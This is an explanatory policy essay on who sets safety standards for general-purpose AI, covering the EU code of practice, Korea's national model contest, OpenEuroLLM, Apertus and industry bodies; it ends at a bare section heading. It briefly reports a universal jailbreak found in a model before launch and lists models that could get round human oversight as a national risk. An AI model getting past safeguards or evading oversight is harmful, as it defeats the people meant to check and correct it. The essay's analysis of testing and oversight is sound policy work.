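# Who sets safety standards for general-purpose AI models built or overseen by public-private consortia

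## What a safety standard is, and what a consortium controls

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written, repeatable requirement or test used to judge whether a model, or the company that develops it, is acceptable. It has become harder to decide who should write these standards as governments and AI companies have begun to work as partners. Governments provide money, chips and scientific data, while companies provide models and staff who know how to test them. Some people who draft the tests work for organisations that will later have to pass them.

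State bodies and companies often organise this work formally through a public-private consortium, in which they pool money, staff, authority or compute. Compute means the chips, data centres and machine time needed to train, test and run a model.

A developer trains a general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, on broad data, and other firms can then build it into many products. The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *General-purpose AI models* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, defines these models by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic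 risk", and the European Commission expects these duties to apply to only a small number of providers.

### One requirement, from draft to penalty

In the EU, a requirement to test before release whether a model can help with cyberattacks begins as a general legal duty. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties don't specify which attacks to try, how many attempts to allow or what result is too dangerous.

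A standard-setter, the body that decides the text of a standard, has to fill that gap. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the experts' statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Companies, academics and civil-society groups sent in almost 430 submissions, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, a survey by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) then turned the duties into a procedure.

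A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a framework for managing systemic risks, including cyber offence, which every signatory has to examine. The company works out scenarios in which its model helps an attacker. It gathers outside information, such as records of past incidents, runs evaluations on the model and estimates the risk. Then it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must complete this cycle at least once before putting the model on the market.

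The company also decides what level of risk is acceptable. Under the code, each signatory describes and justifies its own acceptance criteria, including risk tiers and the safeguards for each tier. One developer might set its limit at a model that can guide an unskilled user through an attack on a hospital network, while another might set it at a lower or higher level of capability.

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. The developer can do this itself, or an external auditor can. An external auditor is a person or firm outside the developer that checks its safety controls, whoever pays for the work. A state testing institute can also examine the model, usually by agreement with the developer. These government bodies include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).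 Auditing the controls does not replace testing the model, because a company may follow its own cyber procedure exactly and still release a model that is good at breaking into networks if the procedure is weak.

Under the European code, the developer does the first check and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming it. If it uses all the time allowed, officials first see the framework about a week before release.

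Penalties depend on the law behind the code, the EU AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with powers to demand information, obtain access to a model and recall it. The Act also provides for fines. Signing the code is voluntary, but complying with the Act is not, so a company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance another way. CSET notes that signing reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty, but Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code therefore gives companies less legal protection than a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

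A company can also promise to meet the same requirement. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. A signatory that skipped its cyber test would break its promise, but any legal penalty would have to come from outside the accord.

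### Consortia that build models and consortia that write standards

The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme for building and applying models, connects the department's 17 national laboratories, with their scientific data and computers, to private companies. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI among the first partners, and the department now lists more than 60. South Korea runs its project as a contest. Its science ministry gives chips to several company-led consortia, each of which trains a model, and drops the weaker consortia after each round. Three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage, remained in August 2026 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

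Other consortia produce tests and drafts. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Collaboration* page describes a consortium of companies, universities and research institutes that advises the government on technical and policy matters, and whose findings go into national and international discussions of safety norms. Its American counterpart, the AI Consortium of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), prepares early drafts for private standards bodies to develop, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

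A company can join both kinds of consortium. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are Genesis partners and also members of the NIST consortium, as the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. NVIDIA, another Genesis partner, announced that it had joined the NIST group in *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, whose title uses the group's earlier name. Membership in both is not improper in itself, and a company may well send engineers to one and policy staff to the other. But it has the same commercial interest in both, and what it learns in one is useful in the other.

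The two kinds also overlap. The Genesis Mission's consortium has one working group on developing and validating models and another on data integration and standards. People who join to build a model can therefore help decide how to check it.

### Money, compute and the authority to say what "safe" means

Public-private consortia concentrate money, compute and the authority to define safety. A body that holds any of these can shape a standard without voting on its text.

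Korea's three surviving teams were to share about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026. Officials valued that support at about 120 billion won, or 40 billion per team, based on six months' rental (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, a Korean-language report of the ministry's briefing). *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reported that a separate programme for frontier models should start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won. A ministry that can end a team's support at the next review does not need a seat on a standards committee, because the teams will build whatever it rewards. Money also affects who can help draft standards, since drafting takes months of meetings and a large company can pay specialists to attend all of them, which a tenants' group or a small union usually cannot do.

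Compute matters because a test has no effect unless someone can run it. Serious cyber evaluations may need many long attempts on a full-strength model. The developer has the machines and the model, so unless a law grants access, the developer decides what outsiders can try. Compute also affects requirements less directly through the European code, whose signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". The state of the art in testing is largely what the best-equipped laboratories have managed to do. The requirement therefore rises for everyone, including poorer rivals, when those laboratories improve their methods, even if nobody amends the code, and it stays low for any type of test they neglect.

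The authority to define safety is the least visible of these and probably the most important. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all, so whoever draws up the list of tests decides which harms count. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that "whoever sets the safety standards sets the terms of debate." Nguyen expects the six companies in the White House Accord, left to themselves, to measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber, biological and chemical work, and how controllable it is. National security officials would want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil-society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information. All of these are reasonable to measure,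 but if a standard covered only the companies' list, a model could pass and still leak a person's medical history.

Korea's contest shows how much scoring rules can affect the outcome, although the ministry was judging quality and usefulness more than safety. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25. Motif Technologies, a startup, had the highest-performing model from any country outside the United States and China on one global index, but it lost its place because evaluators rated it lower on usability. The best and worst teams were only 2.4 to 5 points apart in each category, so a different weighting might have kept Motif in the contest. The ministry then said it would consult the three remaining teams on the criteria for the next round, as Lee reported, though the teams have no formal vote on them.

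The ministry randomly selected 200 members of the public from about 1,400 applicants and screened them for conflicts of interest, and 185 took part in the evaluation. Their scores counted for 10 of the 100 points. 안 reported that, according to the ministry, these scores did not affect which teams were eliminated.

### Accountability

People without influence over a standard may still be able to hold its makers to account afterwards. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, gave that idea a usable definition. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes a relation between an actor and a "forum", the person or body before whom the actor must answer. It has these stages:

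- **Information.** The actor must tell the forum what it did and justify it.
- **Questioning.** The forum can interrogate the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate.
- **Consequences.** The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result.

The forum need not impose consequences in every case, as long as the actor may face them. Consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish an agency can expose it, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. The actor's obligation can also be self-imposed, as in Bovens's example of voluntary audits. A voluntary audit of an AI company could therefore qualify, provided that the auditor can ask awkward questions and the answers may have consequences for the company.

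Publishing a safety report does not qualify by itself, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it. Consultation does not qualify either, because the people who sent submissions on the European code did so before the decision and gained no power to judge the result. The relation between a developer and the AI Office has all three stages, at least on paper, but the forum is a public office. An employee who believes the company rigged its cyber test, or a user whose bank account an attacker emptied with the model's help, needs to know who owes *them* an explanation, whether they can question it, and what happens if it is inadequate.

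### Capture and honest reliance on expertise

Capture happens when a rule-maker gradually comes to serve those it should oversee. It is easy to allege because almost every AI standard-setter talks to AI companies. They have good reason to, since the firms that build frontier models have much of the practical knowledge about them, and a rule-maker that refused to talk to those firms would probably write worse tests.

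A rule-maker can rely on industry without being captured by it if it asks companies for facts, such as what a test costs or how often it raises a false alarm, checks them elsewhere where it can, and stays free to reach an answer the companies dislike. A captured body puts the companies' interests in place of evidence. One test for capture is whether the body would have written different rules if the companies had wanted the opposite result and the facts had been the same. Nobody can observe that directly, so outsiders have to look at whether the body had independent sources of knowledge, whether it ever decided against the companies, and whether it gave its reasons.

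These signs can conflict, and for the European code they do not prove capture. EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. A critic could read that as an admission of capture, and could add that signatories write their own acceptance criteria. But CSET judged that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", which would be unexpected if industry had captured the drafting.

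A body's composition also matters, especially for a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs and funds to write and enforce rules for its own members, sometimes under a government supervisor. The American example in finance has thousands of members and public-interest directors on its board, which the Council on Foreign Relations article treats as protection against capture by a few firms. An AI body that began with six members would lack the protection of a large membership.

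### Four views on who should write the standards

- The AI companies should write them, through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, because they know the models best and can revise a test as fast as the models change.
- Companies should write them together with a government testing institute, which can examine models itself and has no product to sell.
- Legislators should set the requirements in law and a regulator should enforce them, because a voluntary standard cannot bind a company that prefers to ignore it.
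- Workers and users should have a vote on them, because they live with the harms that a standard permits.

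## Who decides what is safe when a model is built with public money

All four views assume that a private company builds the model. Governments now fund some models, in whole or in part, and supporters of publicly owned AI see this as a more direct means of control than a committee or a statute.

### The case for publicly owned AI

A funder can set terms before training starts, whereas a regulator usually first sees a model after the company has spent its money and made its plans. The funder can require a particular safety test, publication of the results or a way for outsiders to complain. It needs no new law to do this, because the developer accepts the terms in return for the grant. The terms are also easier to enforce if the funder pays in instalments, because it can withhold the next one from a developer that breaks a condition.

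Supporters also want the result to be open. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) along with the data and code, a university laboratory or a newspaper can test the model without asking permission. OpenEuroLLM is an EU-funded project to build models for Europe's languages. LUMI, a European supercomputing centre in Finland, makes part of this case for the project, promising that its models, software, data and evaluation will all be fully open. A public laboratory also has no shareholders, so it should have less reason to release a model that did badly in a test. California's planned CalCompute consortium for public computing power is based on similar hopes.

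How well this works depends on what public funders ask for. The Korean contest and the Genesis Mission both bring companies into a state programme. OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Swiss model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. A dash in the table means that a point remains open, not that the project has no answer.

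| | Korean national project | Apertus | OpenEuroLLM | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays, and how much** | Science ministry: chips worth about 40 billion won per team for late 2026, plus data | Swiss public institutions; total — | €37.4 million budget, including €20.6 million from the EU | US Department of Energy; total and companies' share — |
| **Whose compute** | Rented chips; two contestants were the first suppliers | National supercomputing centre | Public supercomputing centres; not yet enough for the final models | The department's national laboratories; companies' share — |
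| **Who wrote the safety requirements** | Ministry and its agencies, in talks with the contestants | The developers, in an 11-article charter of values | Partners promise to work within EU rules; any further safety text — | One consortium working group covers standards; safety text — |
| **Who tests** | A state agency, with the AI Safety Institute's help in the first round | A language model applied the charter during training; other safety tests — | Consortium partners help to evaluate | One working group covers validation; outside testers — |
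| **What is public** | Teams' total scores and the best score in each category; the published breakdowns do not give safety's share | The charter's method and survey | A promise of open models, software, data and evaluation | — |
| **Can an outsider complain?** | Eliminated teams can object; a route for the public — | — | — | — |

### How much safety counted in Korea's contest

The science ministry chose five company-led teams in August 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* lists them as Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The ministry planned to eliminate teams every six months until two remained in 2027. The state would provide chips, 10 billion won of shared data and 2.8 billion won for each team's specialised datasets, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive*.

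The chip support grew as the number of teams fell. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*, put it at about 500 Nvidia B200 chips in late 2025, 768 in the first half of 2026 and around 1,000 in the second half. These figures are per team. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, spoke of 1,000 chips for each team in a briefing that 안 (2026) reported in Korean in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*.

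The state rented the chips, at first from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, so two contestants were doing business with the ministry that was evaluating them. The arrangement was not purely an advantage, because they received no state-funded chips while the leases ran. Digital Today reported that SK Telecom was still a leasing contractor in the second round.

The competing teams also helped decide how they would be evaluated. According to Digital Today, the ministry, its IT promotion agency (NIPA) and all five teams held several discussions to settle the method for the first round. Kim reported that the ministry consulted teams again before the second round and said that none of the four objected to the final plan.

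Safety counted for less than 10 of the 100 points in the first round of that scheme. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, carried 40 points, and 10 of those came from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), another state body. That test covered mathematics, knowledge and long texts as well as reliability and safety, and the AI Safety Institute helped with the last two. The published breakdown does not show safety's exact share.

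The ministry treated independence from foreign technology very differently. Each team had to train its model from freshly initialised weights, so it could borrow an open design but not somebody else's trained model. It also had to keep control of the model in any circumstances and respect software licences. Naver Cloud scored well enough to finish in the top four, but the ministry eliminated it because experts doubted its independence. Advocates of publicly owned AI can fairly cite this decision as a case of a public funder enforcing a condition against a powerful company. But the published accounts of the contest describe no such minimum for safety. According to Digital Today, even the "ethical" part of the independence review concerned licences and the disclosure of sources.

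In the second round the NIA test rose to 15 points and covered seven areas, with Korean language and following instructions added. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) gave the top score on this test as 13.4 and the average across the four teams as 13.05. If the seven areas carried equal weight, safety was worth about two points in 100. The ministry has not published the weights, but they would not have mattered much. With that average and top score, no team can have scored below about 12.0, so the whole test separated the best team from the worst by at most about 1.4 points. Motif Technologies, the team that was eliminated, finished 3.2 points behind the next team, LG, with 65.8 against 69.0, so differences in safety scores cannot have decided the elimination.

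All four models may have been about equally safe, or the questions may have been too easy to tell them apart, as scores averaging 87 per cent of the maximum might suggest. Outsiders can't tell which without separate safety scores and, ideally, some of the questions. *AI Safety Assessment*, from Korea's AI Safety Institute (AISI), lists risks that need national attention, including models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could get round human oversight. The published descriptions of the contest refer only to "safety" and don't specify any risks.

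A benchmark inside a funding contest is also a weaker check than a test that a model must pass before release. In August 2026, South Korea had no system for testing models before release, and none of the national models had gone through such a test, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The ministry could cut off a team's access to chips over a poor score, but the team could still put its existing model on the market.

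The third round could further reduce the weight given to safety, without anyone intending it. After the second round, contestants complained that a developer could raise its benchmark score by training narrowly for the test. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, reported in Korean that a US data company had approached teams offering to help them do this. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the main global benchmark, found no evidence of systematic memorisation, though an industry source pointed out that the company sees only a model's answers, not its training. An employee of one surviving team wanted benchmarks to count for less. That is a reasonable response to gaming, but the safety questions are part of the benchmark marks, so they would count for less too unless the ministry moved them.

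Eliminated teams can object. In the first round they had 10 days to do so, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Motif objected in August 2026, requesting detailed scores and the reasons for the experts' marks, and asking whether users had tested the models without knowing who made them. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reported that Motif was not asking for its place back. Motif's complaint that its 16-point lead over LG on the global benchmark had shrunk to about four points in the contest is weaker than it sounds, because 16 points out of 100 equals four on a 25-point scale.

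The ministry had promised a decision within 15 days, but it released the four totals the night Motif announced its objection, after the other teams had supported disclosure, according to Kim. A week earlier, under public criticism, it had released the leading scores in each category. Complaints therefore produced information quickly, but Motif had a formal right to object because it had competed. A hospital worried about how one of these models would handle patient data would have needed another way to raise its concern.

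### How Apertus's developers chose its values

The Swiss developers addressed how a model should answer when people disagree about morals, politics or culture, a question largely left out of the Korean marking scheme. Their technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes how they condensed Swiss and international constitutional norms into a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, each summarising one principle for the model to follow.

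They then asked 163 Swiss residents what they thought of it, recruiting some through Prolific, an online service that finds people for studies, and others through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. The developers mainly wanted to know whether people broadly agreed with the principles and whether the values were suitable for training a model. They concluded that the charter "captures shared Swiss values."

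The charter was applied in training through a method called "LLM-as-judge". A second language model receives the charter in its instructions and judges possible answers to a contested question. Those judgements are then used to train the main model towards answers that fit the charter better. People wrote the principles and others approved them, but the second model's judgements determined what they meant in each case, and a principle such as fairness leaves a great deal open to interpretation.

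Of the four projects, this one is the clearest example of developers asking members of the public about a model's values, and the developers explain openly how they did it. But the survey only weakly supports their conclusion. Even a random sample of 163 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. This sample was not random, and people who sign up for studies may differ from their neighbours in age, education and interest in technology. The residents were also responding to a list the developers had already written, so their approval does not show what they would have put on it themselves.

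People also agree easily on broad principles. Most will endorse both honesty and kindness, but the two can conflict when an honest answer would hurt someone. A survey of general agreement gives the judging model little help with such conflicts. It would be more informative to show residents pairs of real answers on a disputed subject and compare their choices with the judge's. The results do suggest that participants found the charter acceptable, which is worth knowing, but calling its contents "shared Swiss values" goes well beyond that finding.

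The developers plan to open the charter to revision by other institutions and communities through what they call a democratised process. That would deal with the problem that the list is already finished, provided that participants can change the text and the developers retrain the model to match.

Apertus only partly supports the argument about grant conditions. Its developers say the charter follows the goals of the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme to which the model belongs, so this looks more like public researchers setting a standard for themselves than a funder imposing one. The charter also concerns disputed values, whereas finding out whether a model can help someone break into a power company's network takes technical testing rather than a survey of residents.

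### Openness without enough compute, and partners with their own models

OpenEuroLLM comes closest to what supporters of public AI describe, and its main difficulty so far has been a lack of resources. Work began in February 2025, according to the launch statement from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, one of the partners. heise online's *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse* gives the total budget as €37.4 million. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* attributes all of it to the European Commission, but the Commission's project page lists only €20.65 million of EU funding, so the rest probably comes from elsewhere. Korea's chip support for three teams over six months is worth roughly $90 million, more than OpenEuroLLM's entire budget.

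The consortium includes four public supercomputing centres, in Spain, Italy, Finland and the Netherlands. Even so, in a progress report from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen after the first year, project coordinator Jan Hajič of Charles University named "securing more compute for creating the final models" as a significant remaining challenge. Any openness the partners promise has little value to users until someone trains the models.

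The partners undertake to respect European values and work within Europe's regulatory framework, which includes the AI Act's duties on model providers. They also do some of the checking themselves. Tübingen AI Center's *Open-Source Large Language Models for Transparent AI in Europe* describes the centre's role as both building and evaluating the models. Open release is a safeguard because outsiders could repeat the evaluation, provided the partners publish the data and tests as promised. The project's Open Strategic Partnership Board also brings in outside experts, but LUMI describes their role as cooperation, which is weaker than a right to reject a model.

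Companies have influence in this public project as well. Peter Sarlin, who leads it with Hajič, comes from the Finnish laboratory Silo AI, which the US chipmaker AMD now owns. AMD sells the kind of chip the project is short of. This doesn't make Sarlin's judgement suspect, but a grant agreement ought to deal with such an interest openly.

Open release also creates a safety risk. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone with suitable computers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A funder who insists on open release therefore needs the model to be tested for dangerous capabilities beforehand. The risk may be small for a modest model, but it grows with the model's abilities.

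The Genesis Mission gives the government a different kind of leverage, because its company partners bring models they already sell. The Department of Energy can set conditions on how those models run in its laboratories. It has much less control over the same models when a partner sells them to a bank or a school, because it did not pay for them. For public support to give the public control, the department would need the right to refuse a partner's model on safety grounds, even if the company's staff in the mission's working groups disagreed. Preferably, it would also have a duty to publish its reasons.

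### The state as funder, judge and customer

Critics of publicly owned AI argue that a government that pays for a model, provides its computers and judges its safety has a conflict of interest of its own. Korea offers the most evidence on this because many of the bodies involved belong to or depend on the same ministry.

According to ETRI, a state research institute, the teams got data from the NIA and chips through NIPA. The NIA also ran the benchmark that included safety, and NIPA helped to settle the marking scheme. The AI Safety Institute is attached to ETRI, which comes under the science ministry, according to the Korean-language article *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). ETRI was also a member of NC AI's team, so in the first round the safety assessor's parent body was helping to build one of the models under assessment.

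The ministry eliminated NC AI in that round, so any favour the tie may have brought the team was not enough to save it. The record gives little reason to think the ministry was protecting a favourite, particularly as it eliminated Naver Cloud at the same time.

The greater danger is probably that the ministry and all the teams want the programme as a whole to look good. An assessor can treat the contestants fairly and still be reluctant to publish a result that embarrasses all of them. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* says the AI Safety Institute's mission includes helping Korean companies become more competitive and expand abroad. The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, but published only a list of the models and the kinds of test. 이 reported that people in the industry suspected the institute was uneasy about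 exposing the gap between foreign models and those in the national project. They were guessing at its motives, though what it chose to publish is consistent with their guess.

The exception was a model by Kakao, which was not one of the selected teams. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that Kakao's model did better on several safety benchmarks than two foreign models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3. Readers can't learn much from a favorable comparison when the tester withholds most of the others.

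The institute has since become more open. In June 2026 it published detailed figures from a joint test with Singapore, which found that AI agents could do a task well and still mishandle sensitive data. The institute withheld the models' names. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish as much as possible from future tests unless the company concerned refuses. This is a clear improvement, but companies can still block publication. A funder could prevent that by making publication a condition of receiving the chips.

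The state's interests are about to become more complicated. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, plans to train the national model on security data and have a cybersecurity version ready by the end of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end*. The government would then depend on the model for its own defence. In the separate frontier programme, it will invest in return for equity. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the 4.7 trillion won consists of 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data, with private investors matching the state's money. In October officials had not yet decided who could take part or whether to admit foreign investors, so there was time to write safety conditions into the terms.

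Owning equity changes the state's incentives. If a model fails a safety test, a ministry that gave a grant suffers some embarrassment, while one that owns shares may also lose money. The failure could also delay a model that Ryu has called a national security and strategic asset. State ownership can therefore create the same temptation to overlook a bad result that supporters of public AI hope to avoid by doing without private shareholders.

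They can fairly reply that a private developer also funds, builds and judges its own model, and that a minister at least has to answer to parliament. Parliamentary questioning is an advantage over a company's internal review. Lee reported that Bae faced such questioning at the National Assembly's annual audit in October, but in the exchange Lee described, Bae was defending the project against the suspicion that the government was about to scrap it. Legislators can ask useful questions about safety only if somebody gives them results to examine.

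Japan's AI Safety Institute has taken a different approach to the problem of self-assessment. In the Japanese-language presentation *JAI-Trust*, 関根 (2026) argues that judging one's own model is difficult or even insincere, and that criteria set by a single organisation are not enough. About 60 people attended the first meeting of a project to build a shared safety benchmark from the bottom up. Most appear to be developers and researchers, so the project spreads authorship across many organisations but does not necessarily involve the public. It would still make it harder for one ministry to choose questions that suit its own model.

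Korea could separate the roles without giving up public funding. The ministry could keep paying for the chips while a tester outside its control ran and published the safety evaluation, and a failed test could end a team's support just as a failed independence review did. However, a funder cannot control models it does not fund. The Korean project originally aimed for about 95 per cent of the performance of leading global models, and the government now accepts that rapid progress elsewhere has made this harder. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told the Korea Times that once a frontier model emerged, companies and public institutions would probably use it rather than the national foundation model. If they choose a private or foreign model, the conditions attached to the publicly funded chips will not apply to it.

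## The case for standards written by the AI companies

Most people use AI models that private companies trained with their own money, so grant conditions don't apply. Someone still has to decide how the companies should test these models, and supporters of company-written standards point out that the people best able to design the tests mostly work for the developer or its competitors.

### What the companies know and what they can pay for

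A developer's staff watch a model fail for months before anyone outside the company sees it. They know which safeguards they added late and which attacks got past earlier versions. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Gadinis argues that the companies have already turned much of this knowledge into working procedures. Gadinis cites Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, which has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. The company once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to a small group of partners working on cyber defence and widened access only in July, after the federal government agreed.

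Both decisions presumably cost the companies sales, which makes them better evidence than a published principle. But another of Gadinis's examples shows the limits of inside knowledge. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to the UK AI Security Institute before launch, and the institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. OpenAI's engineers had missed the flaw or left it unfixed, even though they knew the model far better than the institute's testers did.

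The argument from speed is harder to dispute. Frontier AI is "moving too fast for traditional bureaucracy", according to Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson seems to agree. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Johnson considered the proposals of the House's AI task force "rendered obsolete", partly by technological progress.

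An industry body can publish a rough first version of a standard and correct it later. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, did this with a common scale for rating how serious it is when someone gets past a model's cyber safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* calls the scale version 1.0 and invites comments until 21 December. The Forum will check whether different assessors reach similar ratings and will update the scale as attacks change. It will consult its members when deciding which comments to accept, so the companies have the final say.

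The remaining advantage is money. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote in July 2026 that most of the funding for a testing body would have to come from industry "to attract world-class technical talent and provide the necessary compute resources", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Google makes a similar point about pay, and adds that the body's staff could hold security clearances, which would let them read the relevant classified information while designing a test for, say, biological weapons.

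This is a good argument for charging the companies but a weaker one for letting them write the standards, because a government could impose a fee on every frontier developer and give the money to a body that the developers do not control.

### Keeping a president out of the standards

Government supervision would make an industry standard harder to ignore, but Gadinis warns that it could also expose the standard to pressure from the president. In September 2026 President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Gadinis reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* to mean that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The president could fire the head of a new AI regulator at will, and so could press that person to soften the tests if he thought the risks were exaggerated, or to make them harsher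 if he disliked a particular company.

In June 2026, new export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Silicon Valley leaders also complained that the moves were ad hoc, which is a fair complaint even if officials were right about the models, because developers can't prepare for unwritten tests.

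Gadinis would rely instead on a written standard and auditors who check each company against it. The precedent is international accounting. In 1973 accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write common rules, and for about 25 years it was, in Gadinis's word, a "club". Then the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the rule-writing board became independent of the accounting industry, which paid for it. Board members had to work full-time and cut their ties to accounting firms, and a foundation outside their control paid their salaries. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

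This history only partly favors AI companies. The accounting industry kept paying for the rules but gave up control of the text, and only because a government regulator would not otherwise accept them. Officials also held the later veto over appointments. If Gadinis is right about *Slaughter*, the American officials among them now answer to the president too. But blocking an appointment is a much smaller power than rewriting a test, and they share it with the European Commission and others.

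Gadinis also claims that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own system "almost intact". That seems too strong, because CSET judges that the safety chapter of the code under the Act goes well beyond what the industry was doing.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its core objectives included minimising risks and enabling independent safety evaluations, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). In its founding statement, the forum left its charter, governance and funding to the founding companies, and promised to consult civil society and set up an advisory board with members from varied backgrounds.

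Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and in March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Competitors normally have good reason to keep their models' weaknesses secret, so this sharing is useful, and an outside regulator might struggle to organise it. The Forum calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit" in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), and concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. It cannot fine a member or stop a release, so its guidance affects a model only if the developer adopts it.

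The Appia Foundation focuses more on how to check a finished product. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts large open-source software projects, launched it in June 2026 with 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Appia will write specifications in two layers, one with requirements and guidance and the other with what an assessor needs to check them. A developer that shows its model meets the relevant parts can pass the evidence to its customers. A bank that builds a loan assistant on that model would then assess its own additions instead of testing everything from scratch.

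Reusing evidence in this way could save a great deal of work, but it could also spread mistakes, because every bank that relied on faulty evidence would have the same gap. The membership offers some protection. Mastercard and Siemens put AI into their own products and would suffer from a useless test, and Armilla AI wants evidence that insurers can use to price AI risk. Craig Shank, who directs the foundation, speaks of people whose loans, schools and jobs depend on AI decisions, but no organisation that represents them is among the initial members.

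OpenAI takes part in at least nine standards bodies and industry groups, including Appia, the Forum and the NIST consortium, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Few smaller developers have the staff to take part in so many. OpenAI also asks for a stronger government testing centre, so it isn't presenting industry standards as a replacement for the state.

### How federal oversight fell out of the plan

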